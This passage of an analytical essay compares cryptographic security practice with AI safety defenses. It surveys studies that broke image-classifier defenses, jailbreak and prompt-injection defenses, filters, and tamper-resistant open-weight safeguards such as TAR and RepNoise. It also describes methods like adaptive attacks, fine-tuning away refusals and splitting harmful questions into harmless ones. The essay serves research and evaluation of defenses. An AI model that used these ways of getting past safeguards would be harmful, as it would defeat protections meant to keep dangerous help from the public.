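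Designers responded with methods from hardware security, where attackers measure a chip's power use and get noisy readings. One such method, masking, splits each sensitive value into several shares that reveal it only in combination. On a chip, every additional share makes the attack much harder. A white-box attacker, however, reads the shares without noise and can find the right combination by solving a system of linear equations. Goubin, Rivain and Wang (2020), in *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks*, explain that the computation this takes does not depend on the number of shares. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they assume a defense that works against users of a hosted model will still work once those users have the weights.

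### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, the WhibOx contests have measured how long white-box programs resist attack. Designers upload the source code of a program with a hidden key, and anyone can download it and try to recover the key. In 2017 and 2019 the programs had to perform AES encryption, and in 2021 they had to produce signatures with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme.

The first contest's scoring gave both sides a reason to work hard. According to the WhibOx contest's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017), a program earned one point for surviving its first day, two more for the second and so on, for a total of *n*(*n* + 1)/2 after *n* days. Whoever broke it could claim the same number of points. The winning program scored 406, which corresponds to 28 days.

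| Contest | Task | Entries | Unbroken at the deadline | Time until the last entry fell |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | 94 | 0 | 28 days after its submission |
| 2019 | AES encryption | 27 | 3 | Days or weeks after the deadline |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | 0 | Within 35 hours |

Attackers recovered the key from every one of these 218 programs. In 2017, only 13 entries lasted more than a day, and *Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* (Alpirez Bock and Treff, 2020) reports that most were broken within a few hours. In their conference talk, Goubin and colleagues count 877 breaks of the 94 entries, an average of more than nine each. All three were on the team that broke the winning program in the first contest, which Rivain helped to organize.

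The 2019 entries did better, and three survived. Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, who had also built the 2017 winner, submitted all three. Their programs combined several kinds of masking with deliberately hard-to-read code, and Goubin and colleagues needed new methods to break them. Slides from the WhibOx contest (2019) show that many entries arrived just before submissions closed, which gave attackers less time to work on them.

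The figures for the 2021 contest come from *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022), written by participants including the team that broke the most programs and the team that designed the two most durable ones. Many of the programs failed because of a problem specific to white-box software. Each ECDSA signature needs a secret number that must never repeat, and a program normally gets it from a random number generator. A white-box attacker can switch the generator off, so the designers had to calculate the number from the message. In 60% of the programs, the attacking team found two different messages that produced the same number, which is enough to work out the key.

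The 2024 contest used ECDSA again. The best attackers and the best design have the same number of points on the scoreboard of the WhibOx contest (2024), which suggests that this design was broken too. The winning attackers, most of them from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, competed as "kerckhoffs".

None of these contests followed Kerckhoffs's principle completely. Designers published their code but didn't have to explain it, and part of the protection came from the time attackers needed to understand it. Goubin and colleagues report that nobody has found a provably secure white-box design, so companies use their own designs and keep them secret. The companies accept that such a program may not withstand a well-informed attacker, but think secrecy can make it hard to break in practice. So even cryptographers have relied on some obscurity when the attacker holds the whole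 machine. An AI developer who releases a defended model with a full explanation of the defense would give attackers more than the WhibOx designers did.

### Is a released model more like a white-box program?

A model that has learned to refuse but still contains dangerous knowledge is probably comparable to a white-box program, which has a secret key hidden in its code. The attacker can inspect and change every number in the model file, and the developer is relying on the knowledge being hard to extract. The WhibOx contests, which tested white-box programs, are therefore a more relevant track record than NIST's competitions. Attackers broke all 218 WhibOx programs within weeks, whereas they had broken about half of NIST's 69 post-quantum submissions after six years. The comparison isn't exact, because a key is a short string that an attacker can check immediately, and many WhibOx entries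 may have been hasty or experimental. Still, developers shouldn't expect a hidden capability to stay hidden for years merely because it is hard to locate.

In one way, an open-weight model is harder to protect than a white-box program. White-box designers distinguish between extracting the key and lifting the code, which means copying the whole program and using it as it is. A customer who cannot find the key in a streaming app may not need it if a copy of the app will decrypt films on another machine. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (2021) warns that a scheme secure only against key extraction might not offer any security at all. With open weights, everyone is allowed to copy and run the whole model. Attackers can therefore use the dangerous knowledge without extracting it from the weights, as long as they can get the model to draw on it in its answers.

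White-box designers can still change the key. If a streaming service sent out a new program with a new key every week, a design that took 28 days to break might be good enough for new films. But publishing a better-defended AI model doesn't change the copies people already have of the old one.

The comparison fails for knowledge that the model never had. A white-box program must contain its key in some form to encrypt correctly, but a model can write letters and correct code without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous. If developers keep the relevant texts out of the training data, the weights may not contain that knowledge, so even the most skillful search would not find it. This option, which white-box designers lack, is the best reason to think that some defenses for open weights could do better than the WhibOx programs did.

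How far this helps depends on whether the knowledge is absent. Casper and colleagues note that developers have found it difficult to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Training a finished model until it stops answering may therefore only hide the knowledge, in which case the WhibOx record applies again. Leaving the texts out of training from the start is more promising, though results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless texts, and whether filtering can separate skills as closely related as attacking computers and defending them. An attacker can also train the model on the missing texts. The protection is then the material and work the attacker must provide, which is closer to a cipher's security level than to a secret.

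### Tests that lose their value when published

Withheld test questions raise a problem that keys don't. Outsiders need to know how developers measured a defense to judge it properly, but publishing the measure can make it less reliable. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* connects this to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Once developers know which metric will decide something important, they are likely to optimize for it, and a better score may no longer mean a better system. Yet anyone who examines an AI system without knowing its metrics will misunderstand part of how it works. The paper doesn't resolve this conflict. It says that, to its authors' knowledge, the idea that full disclosure makes a system inherently less useful "does not have a good analogue in security research".

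Publishing the test in advance seems safe for ciphers. NIST announced years ahead how much work it should take to break a submission, and designers could not exploit this because they could meet the requirement only by building a scheme that people couldn't break with less work. Publishing a test may be less safe outside cryptography. A list of harmful requests is a small sample of all the requests a model should refuse, and a developer can train a model to handle the sample without improving anything else. Spam filters have a similar weakness, since senders who know the exact rules can write messages that avoid them.

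Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, tried to measure what happens when a safety prompt becomes widely known. They gave several models a published prompt that the models should refuse, along with shorter, longer and closely matched versions of the same request. Qwen 3 complied with about 30% of attempts that used the published prompt or something very close to it, but with almost none of the other versions. LLaMA 3.3 also refused most versions, but it complied with the exact published wording about 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version, while the older LLaMA 2 failed across the versions, more often as the prompts got longer.

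This result is surprising because one might expect developers to train their models to refuse famous prompts, which would make the models look safer than they are. Libert and Henselmans think that the published prompt entered the training data and created a narrow blind spot. This is an inference, and the prompt may instead have been unusually effective from the start, since people tend to pass around prompts that work. Training two copies of one model, only one of them on data that includes the prompt, would distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a test that used only the published wording would have made LLaMA 3.3 look far worse than it was on most other versions of the prompt, and a developer could have corrected that one failure without making the model much safer.

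Attackers can exploit a published test too. If a defense released for attack counts as broken when the model's score on a named test rises, an attacker could train the model on that test's answers and claim success, although the model would have learned little else. Testing the model on unpublished questions about the same subject would reveal this. Evaluators could follow Kerckhoffs's division by publishing how they write and score the questions, with some examples, and keeping only the current set secret. After each use, they could publish the old set and draw a new one. Outsiders could not check a set for mistakes until it was published, so someone independent of both the developer and the attackers would have to.

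## Have AI defenses published for attack held up?

Few AI defenses published for attack have held up. In four re-evaluations published between 2018 and 2025, researchers attacked 36 defenses, and only two performed about as well as their designers had claimed. Among the post-quantum submissions, 48% failed by Bernstein's count. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because in three of the four re-evaluations the attackers chose which defenses to test. In the fourth, they tested every eligible defense from one conference, and seven of the nine failed.

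### Image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) attacked nine defenses for image classifiers from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The study left out two defenses that came with mathematical proofs and one that covered only attackers without access. Its attacks kept to the limits each team had set, such as how far an attacker may change a pixel. Six defenses failed completely and a seventh partly. All seven relied on gradient masking, which hides harmful inputs from the usual search methods without removing them.

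One of the seven randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. The defense could legitimately keep these random choices secret. Under the strongest attack its designers tried, the classifier still correctly labeled 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The designers dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues optimized their attack over the whole range of random choices and reduced accuracy to zero.

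Both defenses that held up used adversarial training, which makes attacks part of the training process. The designers look for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here *x* is an image with the correct label *y*, δ is the attacker's change to it, ε is the largest permitted change, and *L* measures the model's error. E is the average over the training images. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current model's error, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that the model classifies the altered image correctly.

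A model trained with the better-known version of adversarial training, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of a standard set of small photographs correctly under attack. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% right when nobody attacks it. The other version got 15% right under a tighter limit on the attack, compared with the 16% its designers had claimed. It helped that both teams had claimed fairly little. Another team combined adversarial training with a masking method and claimed 80%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which is lower than Mądry's method achieves by itself.

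Only four of the nine teams had released complete code, and the attackers wrote their own version of each defense. Publishing code would have saved them work, but the papers alone contained enough detail to break the defenses. The attackers posted their results in February 2018, before ICLR met. They formally presented them at another conference, three months after ICLR according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

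Designers then began testing their defenses more seriously. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The designers also shared their code, publicly or on request. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from three leading conferences, choosing only one where several shared an idea. They broke all thirteen, and most added no robustness. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

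The attackers had expected one of the defenses to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the attack the designers had used to test it was partly aimed at fooling components that it didn't need to fool. A better-aimed attack cut the defense's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

In another case, Tramèr and colleagues needed the released code to find the error. The designers had reported that one standard attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and a close variant over 32%, although the two usually differ by a few percentage points. The code revealed that the designers' version of the attack left out a standard step, an omission the paper had not mentioned. The defense itself used the same faulty routine. With a correct attack, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero on one set of images and below 1% on another.

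Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before submitting their paper. All but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply to the first message.

Publishing attacks also led other researchers to rely too much on a checklist for gradient masking. The 2018 paper listed five warning signs and cautioned that they might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that researchers had started to treat passing all five checks as sufficient evidence that a defense did not depend on masking, although a defense can pass them all and still depend on it. Tramèr and colleagues had already warned that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it.

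### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Work on language models lost some of this progress. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues complain that designers went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attacks that ignore how the defense works. They consider this worse than machine learning practice a decade earlier.

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses from 2024 and 2025. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

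Two of the defenses used special wording to keep the model focused on its user's task. Attacks from a fixed list succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate from 2% to 96% against a defense that trained the model on examples of attacks. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

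The same experiments show roughly how much secrecy helped. A defense called MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction and checks whether the model attempts the same actions. Attackers who knew nothing about this method succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who knew the paper and the code succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but far too few to rely on. Google's Model Armor filter is proprietary, and the attackers still got past it more than 90% of the time, although they could see its confidence score for each decision.

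Nasr and colleagues found that people were better attackers than software. They ran an online contest with over 500 participants. In the scenarios where they compared the two, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together broke every scenario. This is one reason they ask designers to release code and give people an easy way to try out a defense.

These figures come from different benchmarks, so they don't show which defense is best. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and the study tested whether they could break a defense rather than the resources they would need to do it.

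### Defenses built into open weights

The best example of a defense published for attack is TAR, a method for making a model's safeguards resist fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) published the code, the defended models and a threat model with their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR first disrupts the model's internal representation of dangerous material, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail. The designers of an earlier method, RepNoise, which makes the representation of harmful material resemble random noise, also released a checkpoint.

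Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, chose these two defenses because their designers had stated clearly what would count as failure. They repeated the designers' attacks on the released checkpoints, using the designers' code. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the training data. The original code had shuffling turned off, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. At two of the three main settings, the most successful run made the RepNoise model about as harmful as the undefended one.

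The repeated test of TAR used multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the repeated runs, the best result for each attack was over 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The published figures were within the range of the new results, so they were not wrong, but they came from too few runs to support a claim about the worst case.

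The published average also made TAR look stronger than it was. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resisted 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same method and data with different settings. The designers' own results included one attack that largely broke the defense. A revised version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of training steps, not the 5,000 that Qi and colleagues quote.

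Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless data restored much of the knowledge the defenses had supposedly removed, and that 100 harmless examples were enough for RepNoise. The knowledge had therefore stayed in the weights, as the comparison with white-box programs would suggest.

Another weakness of the first TAR checkpoint was that it scored above 45% on the same test when the questions came in the model's usual chat format. The designers released a second version without this problem and asked Qi and colleagues to test it. The new version was overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions, and it still failed the repeated attacks. The TAR paper appeared in August 2024, and the preprint of *On Evaluating the Durability* (2024) followed only four months later, in December. Without the weights, outsiders would have had to train their own version, and any failure could have been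 due to their own mistakes.

| Re-evaluation | Defenses tested | What the attackers had | Defenses that held up |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | Papers, and complete code for four | 2 |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | Code for all | 0 |
| Qi and colleagues | 2 | Code and weights for both | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | Varied; one was proprietary | 0 |

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, *TamperBench*, which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, including two that were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Without that limit, an attack could count as a success even if it left the model too damaged to be useful. They rated harmfulness from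 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests.

Every model scored at least 0.74 under its worst attack. Five of the 21 were defended versions of the same Llama model, whose weights the defenses' designers released. TAR did best of these, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, it scored about 0.18 for general ability, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Roughly 0.08 of this 0.27 drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

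Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. These tests used the designers' default settings, so the team then tuned two of the defenses and retested them. Against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, the defense Booster lowered one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength attacks still reached at least 0.82 in every case.

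Newer defenses don't seem to be much better. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav trained their own versions of TAR and of SEAM, a 2025 method meant to make a model break down when someone fine-tunes it for harm. They then used an attack that requires no further training. On one set of harmful questions, it succeeded 85% of the time against the undefended model, 73% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. TAR did better despite being older, and even though Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only that it protected against fine-tuning.

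### Is the problem harder, or is the field badly organized?

Designing a safety defense may be harder than designing a cipher. A cipher's designers build it from simple operations and can add rounds to widen the safety margin, which mainly makes the cipher slower. People who defend a language model start with billions of numbers produced by training, and they have to block harmful answers without spoiling useful ones. A stronger defense can ruin the model, as TAR nearly did.

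The history of image classifiers supports this explanation. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers adopted several practices from cryptography, such as sharing code and attacking their own defenses, but attackers still broke all thirteen defenses tested in 2020. The WhibOx contests also support it, because attackers broke every program even though the contests had fixed rules and rewarded attacks.

The field is badly organized. NIST told designers in advance what their schemes had to withstand, but Nasr and colleagues found no common test for the twelve defenses they attacked, so they had to follow each team's own procedure. Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark because designers of tamper-resistant models used different attacks, threat models and measures of harm.

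Attackers also have less to gain. In a NIST competition, a team that breaks a rival scheme improves its chance of becoming the standard. AI defenses aren't competing for a single place, so breaking one does little for the designers of another. Researchers can build a reputation on attacks, and leading conferences have published several of these re-evaluations. But few people seem to do this work. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four of the re-evaluations in the table, and Mądry, whose adversarial training held up in 2018, co-wrote one in 2020. The contest with 500 participants suggests that more people would attack defenses if someone organized it, though we can't tell from it how many would do so for reputation alone.

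The third difference is that cryptographic standards are reviewed before use. NIST took eight years to get from its call for post-quantum algorithms to its first standards. No comparable body holds back an AI model until outsiders have attacked its defenses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models run rigorous safety evaluations. It also notes that Meta generally publishes no figures for dangerous capabilities when it evaluates its Llama models.

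How the defenses failed helps in weighing the two explanations. Running an attack five times instead of once was enough to break TAR and RepNoise, and Tramèr and colleagues needed only familiar tools. Motivated rivals would probably have found these flaws within a few weeks, before anyone relied on the results. Better institutions would therefore have prevented much misplaced confidence, but they might not have produced a defense that works, which the 2020 results suggest is harder.

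### Selecting survivors when there are hardly any

The formula used earlier for ciphers gives an estimate of how much a competition could help. Suppose that 95% of submitted defenses are flawed, close to the 34 out of 36 that were broken, and that each round of attacks has about a 64% chance of exposing a flawed defense, the rate in NIST's first round. The chance that a surviving defense is flawed is then 87% after one round, 72% after two, 48% after three and 25% after four, the level the post-quantum submissions reached after one round.

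So selection can work even if sound defenses are rare, but it takes more rounds and many more candidates. Out of 100 submissions, about seven would survive four rounds, and five of those would be sound. If attackers are better at finding flaws in AI defenses than in ciphers, fewer rounds are needed. With a 90% chance of exposing each flaw in each round, only 16% of the survivors would be flawed after two rounds. If every submission is flawed, no number of rounds helps, because any survivor has a flaw that nobody has found yet.

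The calculation also assumes that a defense is either sound or flawed, which doesn't fit adversarial training very well. Mądry's classifier got more than half of the attacked images wrong. But because outsiders had tried and failed to lower its score, other researchers could use that score as a baseline. When Tramèr and colleagues later tested defenses that added something to adversarial training, many did worse than adversarial training alone. Public attack could likewise show which partial defenses for language models work as well as their designers claim.

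But a partial defense may not justify releasing a dangerous model. If every candidate in a cipher competition fails, users can often keep their old cipher while the designers try again. Developers of open-weight models have no trusted older defense to go back to, so they would have to delay the release or proceed knowing that attackers can probably remove the safeguards. They might also leave dangerous material out of the training data, an approach that Hossain and colleagues did not test.

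## What counts as breaking an AI defense?

Cryptographers define what counts as a break before anyone attacks, as NIST did for its post-quantum competition. People who attack AI defenses have mostly had to accept the designers' measure of failure, and the same attack can succeed by one reasonable measure and fail by another.

### How a cipher loses

A security definition usually takes the form of a game between an attacker and a challenger, who runs the scheme honestly. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, lists the parts: the challenger sets up the scheme, the attacker makes whatever queries the rules allow, and the game ends with a yes or no on whether the attacker won. The basic game for public-key encryption, indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, grew out of work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in 1982. It goes like this:

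1. The challenger generates a public and a private key and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker encrypts any messages she likes, then submits two different messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁.
3. The challenger flips a coin to pick *b* = 0 or *b* = 1, encrypts m_b, and sends her the result.
4. The attacker computes for as long as the rules allow and guesses *b*. She wins if the guess is right.

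Anyone can win half the time by guessing, so cryptographers measure how far the attacker departs from that:

advantage = |Pr[win] − 1/2|.

The definition of an attacker's advantage uses an absolute value because an attacker who is nearly always wrong could reverse her guesses. A scheme is secure if every attacker with realistic computing power has a negligible advantage, which means the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every higher power of 1/n as the key length *n* grows.

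An attacker can always win this game against the shift cipher. The cipher has no public key, so the challenger encrypts messages for her on request, but she doesn't need any. She submits "aa" and "ab". Under every key, "aa" encrypts to the same letter twice and "ab" to two different letters, so she can tell which one was encrypted, and her advantage is 1/2, the maximum. The same attack works on the scrambled alphabet, despite its 26! keys. Any public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same result also fails, because the attacker can encrypt m₀ herself and compare the result with the ciphertext she was given.

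This definition counts even small leaks as breaks. An attacker who can tell apart the encryptions of two messages she wrote herself may still be far from able to read anyone else's messages. But because the definition is so strict, cryptographers don't have to decide which leaks matter.

It also makes claims easy to check. If someone says she can win 60% of the time, a skeptic can play 1,000 games against her. If she wins 600, the probability of doing that well by guessing is below one in a billion. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) automates this check for AI attackers. The attacking model works in one sealed software environment, and the challenger runs in another, where it draws new secrets for each session and answers only the queries the rules permit. When nobody can run an attack, as with seven-round AES, experts at least agree on what an argument for the attack must show.

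The definition doesn't guarantee that any scheme meets it. To argue that a scheme does, cryptographers rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproven beliefs that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) gives the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption as an example. It concerns a suitable group, which is a set of elements that can be multiplied together, and a fixed element *g* in that group. Someone who sees gˣ and gʸ, with *x* and *y* secret and random, supposedly cannot distinguish gˣʸ from a random element. A security proof then shows that anyone who wins the game could also solve this problem. This leaves only the assumption in doubt. Mathematicians can study it separately, but a new algorithm could still refute it. According to Judson and Feigenbaum, every practical encryption scheme depends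 on some such assumption.

The cryptographer Phillip Rogaway argued in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that definitions have changed his field more than new algorithms or proofs have. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), he added that people invent definitions rather than discover them, and that definitions might change other fields too.

### Three AI claims as games

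Developers make roughly three claims for safety defenses, and each can be written as a game.

| Claim | What the attacker gets | The attacker wins if |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | The chance to send it any text | It gives harmful help |
| The model lacks certain knowledge | The weights | It turns out to have the knowledge |
| The model cannot be retrained to do harm | The weights, and permission to change them | The changed model gives harmful help |

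The rules of play are clear enough. The trouble is in the last column.

When a defense is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, the obvious measure of an attacker's success is Pr[J(x, y) = 1], where *x* is a harmful request, *y* is the model's reply, and *J* is a judge that marks harmful replies with a 1. The measure is only as accurate as *J*. Researchers at first used simple text matching as the judge, and many now use another language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why this works badly. Many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. And if a defense includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful replies the judge misses. Human judges who aren't experts don't do well either, since they can't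 tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

Even a perfect expert would have trouble judging from the text alone whether an attack succeeded. An explanation of how a convincing phishing email works could train office staff or a beginner at fraud. An attacker can also ask the model to repeat a harmful text that she supplied, which puts harmful words in the reply but teaches her nothing. Or she can split a dangerous question into harmless ones and combine the answers, getting what she wanted even though no single reply counts as a successful attack. The reply may also contain only what an internet search would have found.

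Cryptography suggests a way around some of this. The indistinguishability game is equivalent to a condition called semantic security, which says roughly that an attacker who sees the encrypted message can work out no more about it than one who sees only its length. The counterpart for a model would be

advantage = Pr[harm with the model] − Pr[harm without it],

where the same attacker attempts the same task both times and can use the internet. Repeated text and public facts then cancel out, and a series of harmless answers counts if it adds up to something. Unfortunately, nobody can ethically run this experiment for a biological weapon even once. Evaluators would have to use harmless substitute tasks, and they would probably end up arguing about how closely these resemble the real one. The result would also vary with the attacker, because a novice may gain a lot where a specialist gains nothing.

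A defender could avoid every break by making the model refuse everything, so the definition also has to require that the model stay useful. The equivalent requirement for a cipher is that it decrypt correctly, which anyone can check. A language model's usefulness is harder to check because it depends on who is using the model and for what.

The claim that a model lacks knowledge looks more promising because it began with a good definition. Rando and colleagues recall that machine unlearning originally meant removing one training record from a trained model so that the result was indistinguishable from a model trained without it. This is almost the same as the coin-flip game. The challenger gives the attacker either the model that unlearned the record or one trained without it, and the attacker guesses which. Some methods meet this standard exactly for single records.

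Developers who worry about weapons want to remove a whole topic, though, and a topic has no clear boundary. A model can learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without being trained on the book, so it's unclear which texts to leave out of the comparison model's training data. Training that model would also be very expensive. The game might also measure the wrong thing. An attacker could win by noticing that the altered model answers biology questions strangely, without learning anything dangerous. Conversely, both models could have inferred the dangerous facts from harmless texts, and then the defense would pass even though the altered model still contains them. In practice, developers use a test score as the winning condition, but a model can fail to output a fact that is still stored in its weights.

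In a retraining attack, the attacker returns a changed model, so the game needs to limit her effort, or she could return a different model altogether. The game also needs a rule about capability, such as Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit on lost general ability. A limit of 5% or 30% might change some verdicts, and a model that has lost much of its general ability could still be good at one dangerous task.

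A cryptographic definition covers every attacker within the stated limits, including those nobody has thought of. Tamirisa and colleagues made a narrower claim for TAR, calling it the first method to be robust "under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", so their claim covers only the attacks in that evaluation. A defense built for one game can also fail in another, and a person looking for harmful help has no reason to care which game the designers had in mind. Kuo and colleagues, for example, got harmful help from models defended with TAR without retraining them.

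*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) attempts to write formal games for AI systems, with a single game covering confidentiality, integrity and availability. It deals mainly with access control for AI agents, which is probably a good place to start because an agent either opened a forbidden file or didn't. But the framework also counts a loss of helpfulness or harmlessness as a failure, and someone still has to judge whether either has occurred.

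### One attack, two verdicts

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know whether the answers people get from jailbroken models are any good. Grading weapon instructions takes rare expertise, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. A simple instruction was enough to make Llama 3.1 70B refuse such questions over 99% of the time. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the answers with those of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

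tax = (accuracy before the defense − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before the defense.

They calculated jailbroken accuracy only over the questions the model answered, so refusals would not count as wrong answers. Every attack they tried on the mathematics questions got past the refusals, but the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%.

Suppose the original model solves 90 out of 100 problems (an invented figure). A jailbreak gets the defended model to answer all 100, but with a tax of 92%, it solves only 90 × (1 − 0.92) ≈ 7 of them.

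| Criterion for a break | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers forbidden questions | 100 of 100 answered | Broken |
| The attacker regains at least half of the original accuracy | 7 correct, against 90 before | Held |

Either criterion is reasonable. A company that has promised its customers a model that won't discuss a subject cares about the first. Someone worried about weapons probably cares more about the second, though wrong instructions can also hurt people.

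However, the second verdict applies only to that attack. Another of the eight attacks, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, reduced the models' accuracy very little. Cryptographers judge a scheme by the best known attack, and by that rule the defense fails on both criteria.

The two criteria also seem to be converging. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's own models, using five multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to reason as much as possible, and only 2% under the attack that Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest. They advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

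A percentage loss can be misleading because a strong model may remain more dangerous than a weaker one even after a jailbreak reduces its performance. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat an unattacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. The criteria can still give different results on harder tasks, where the loss was larger. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%.

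### Is the problem too vague to study?

Rando and colleagues think research on attacks and defenses for language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. They argue that the problems in this field are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones about image classifiers. Researchers could define a successful attack on an image classifier as one that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and produced the wrong label. Everyone knew real attackers would ignore the limit, but a defense that failed under it was certainly weak, and researchers could use it to compare defenses.

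Nothing similar exists for jailbreaks. The attacker may write anything, and with open weights she may also change the model, so evaluators have far more attacks to search through and more settings to get wrong. Automated searches don't reliably find the worst case for language models, as they did for images. Companies also update hosted models without saying so, so an outsider who tries to repeat an attack may be testing a different system. Prompt injections are a partial exception, because their goal is often definite. If the attacker wants the model to send an email it shouldn't, anyone can check whether it was sent.

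*Position* also considers the reply that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are harder. Another reply is that jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than attacks on classifiers, since some outputs should never appear in any context, whereas a classifier must give each label for the right inputs and no others. Rando and colleagues answer that it is difficult to test whether a model never produces a forbidden output when an attacker can assemble that output from harmless pieces. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but they see little improvement in the worst case.

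They recommend that researchers say whether their work aims to show that a real product gives dangerous help or to advance the science. The first aim doesn't require an exact definition of harm. For the second, researchers should pick a narrow problem with a formal definition, as the image researchers did.

This distinction seems right, and it means the vagueness matters less for attacks. Most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke would have failed under any plausible judge. The missing definition matters more when a defense appears to hold, because nobody can say precisely what it has survived. But a good definition isn't enough to produce a good defense. Image researchers had one, and Rando and colleagues concede that the problem is still open after ten years.

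Security engineers don't have a general definition of "secure" either, because, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* points out, nobody can write one specification that covers every system. They instead write a threat model for a particular use and state what it excludes, so a user who thinks of a new danger can check whether the system was built to withstand it. The paper finds that AI researchers have done much less to specify what their definitions exclude.

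An unsigned web page, *A perspective on AI safety*, suggests borrowing the hardness assumption from cryptography as well. Researchers would state a regularity they have observed in large models as an explicit assumption, then design a defense that works if the assumption is true. If someone broke the defense, researchers could find out whether the design or the assumption was at fault. Mathematicians have studied some hardness assumptions for decades, but a regularity in today's models may not hold in next year's.

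### A proof about filters

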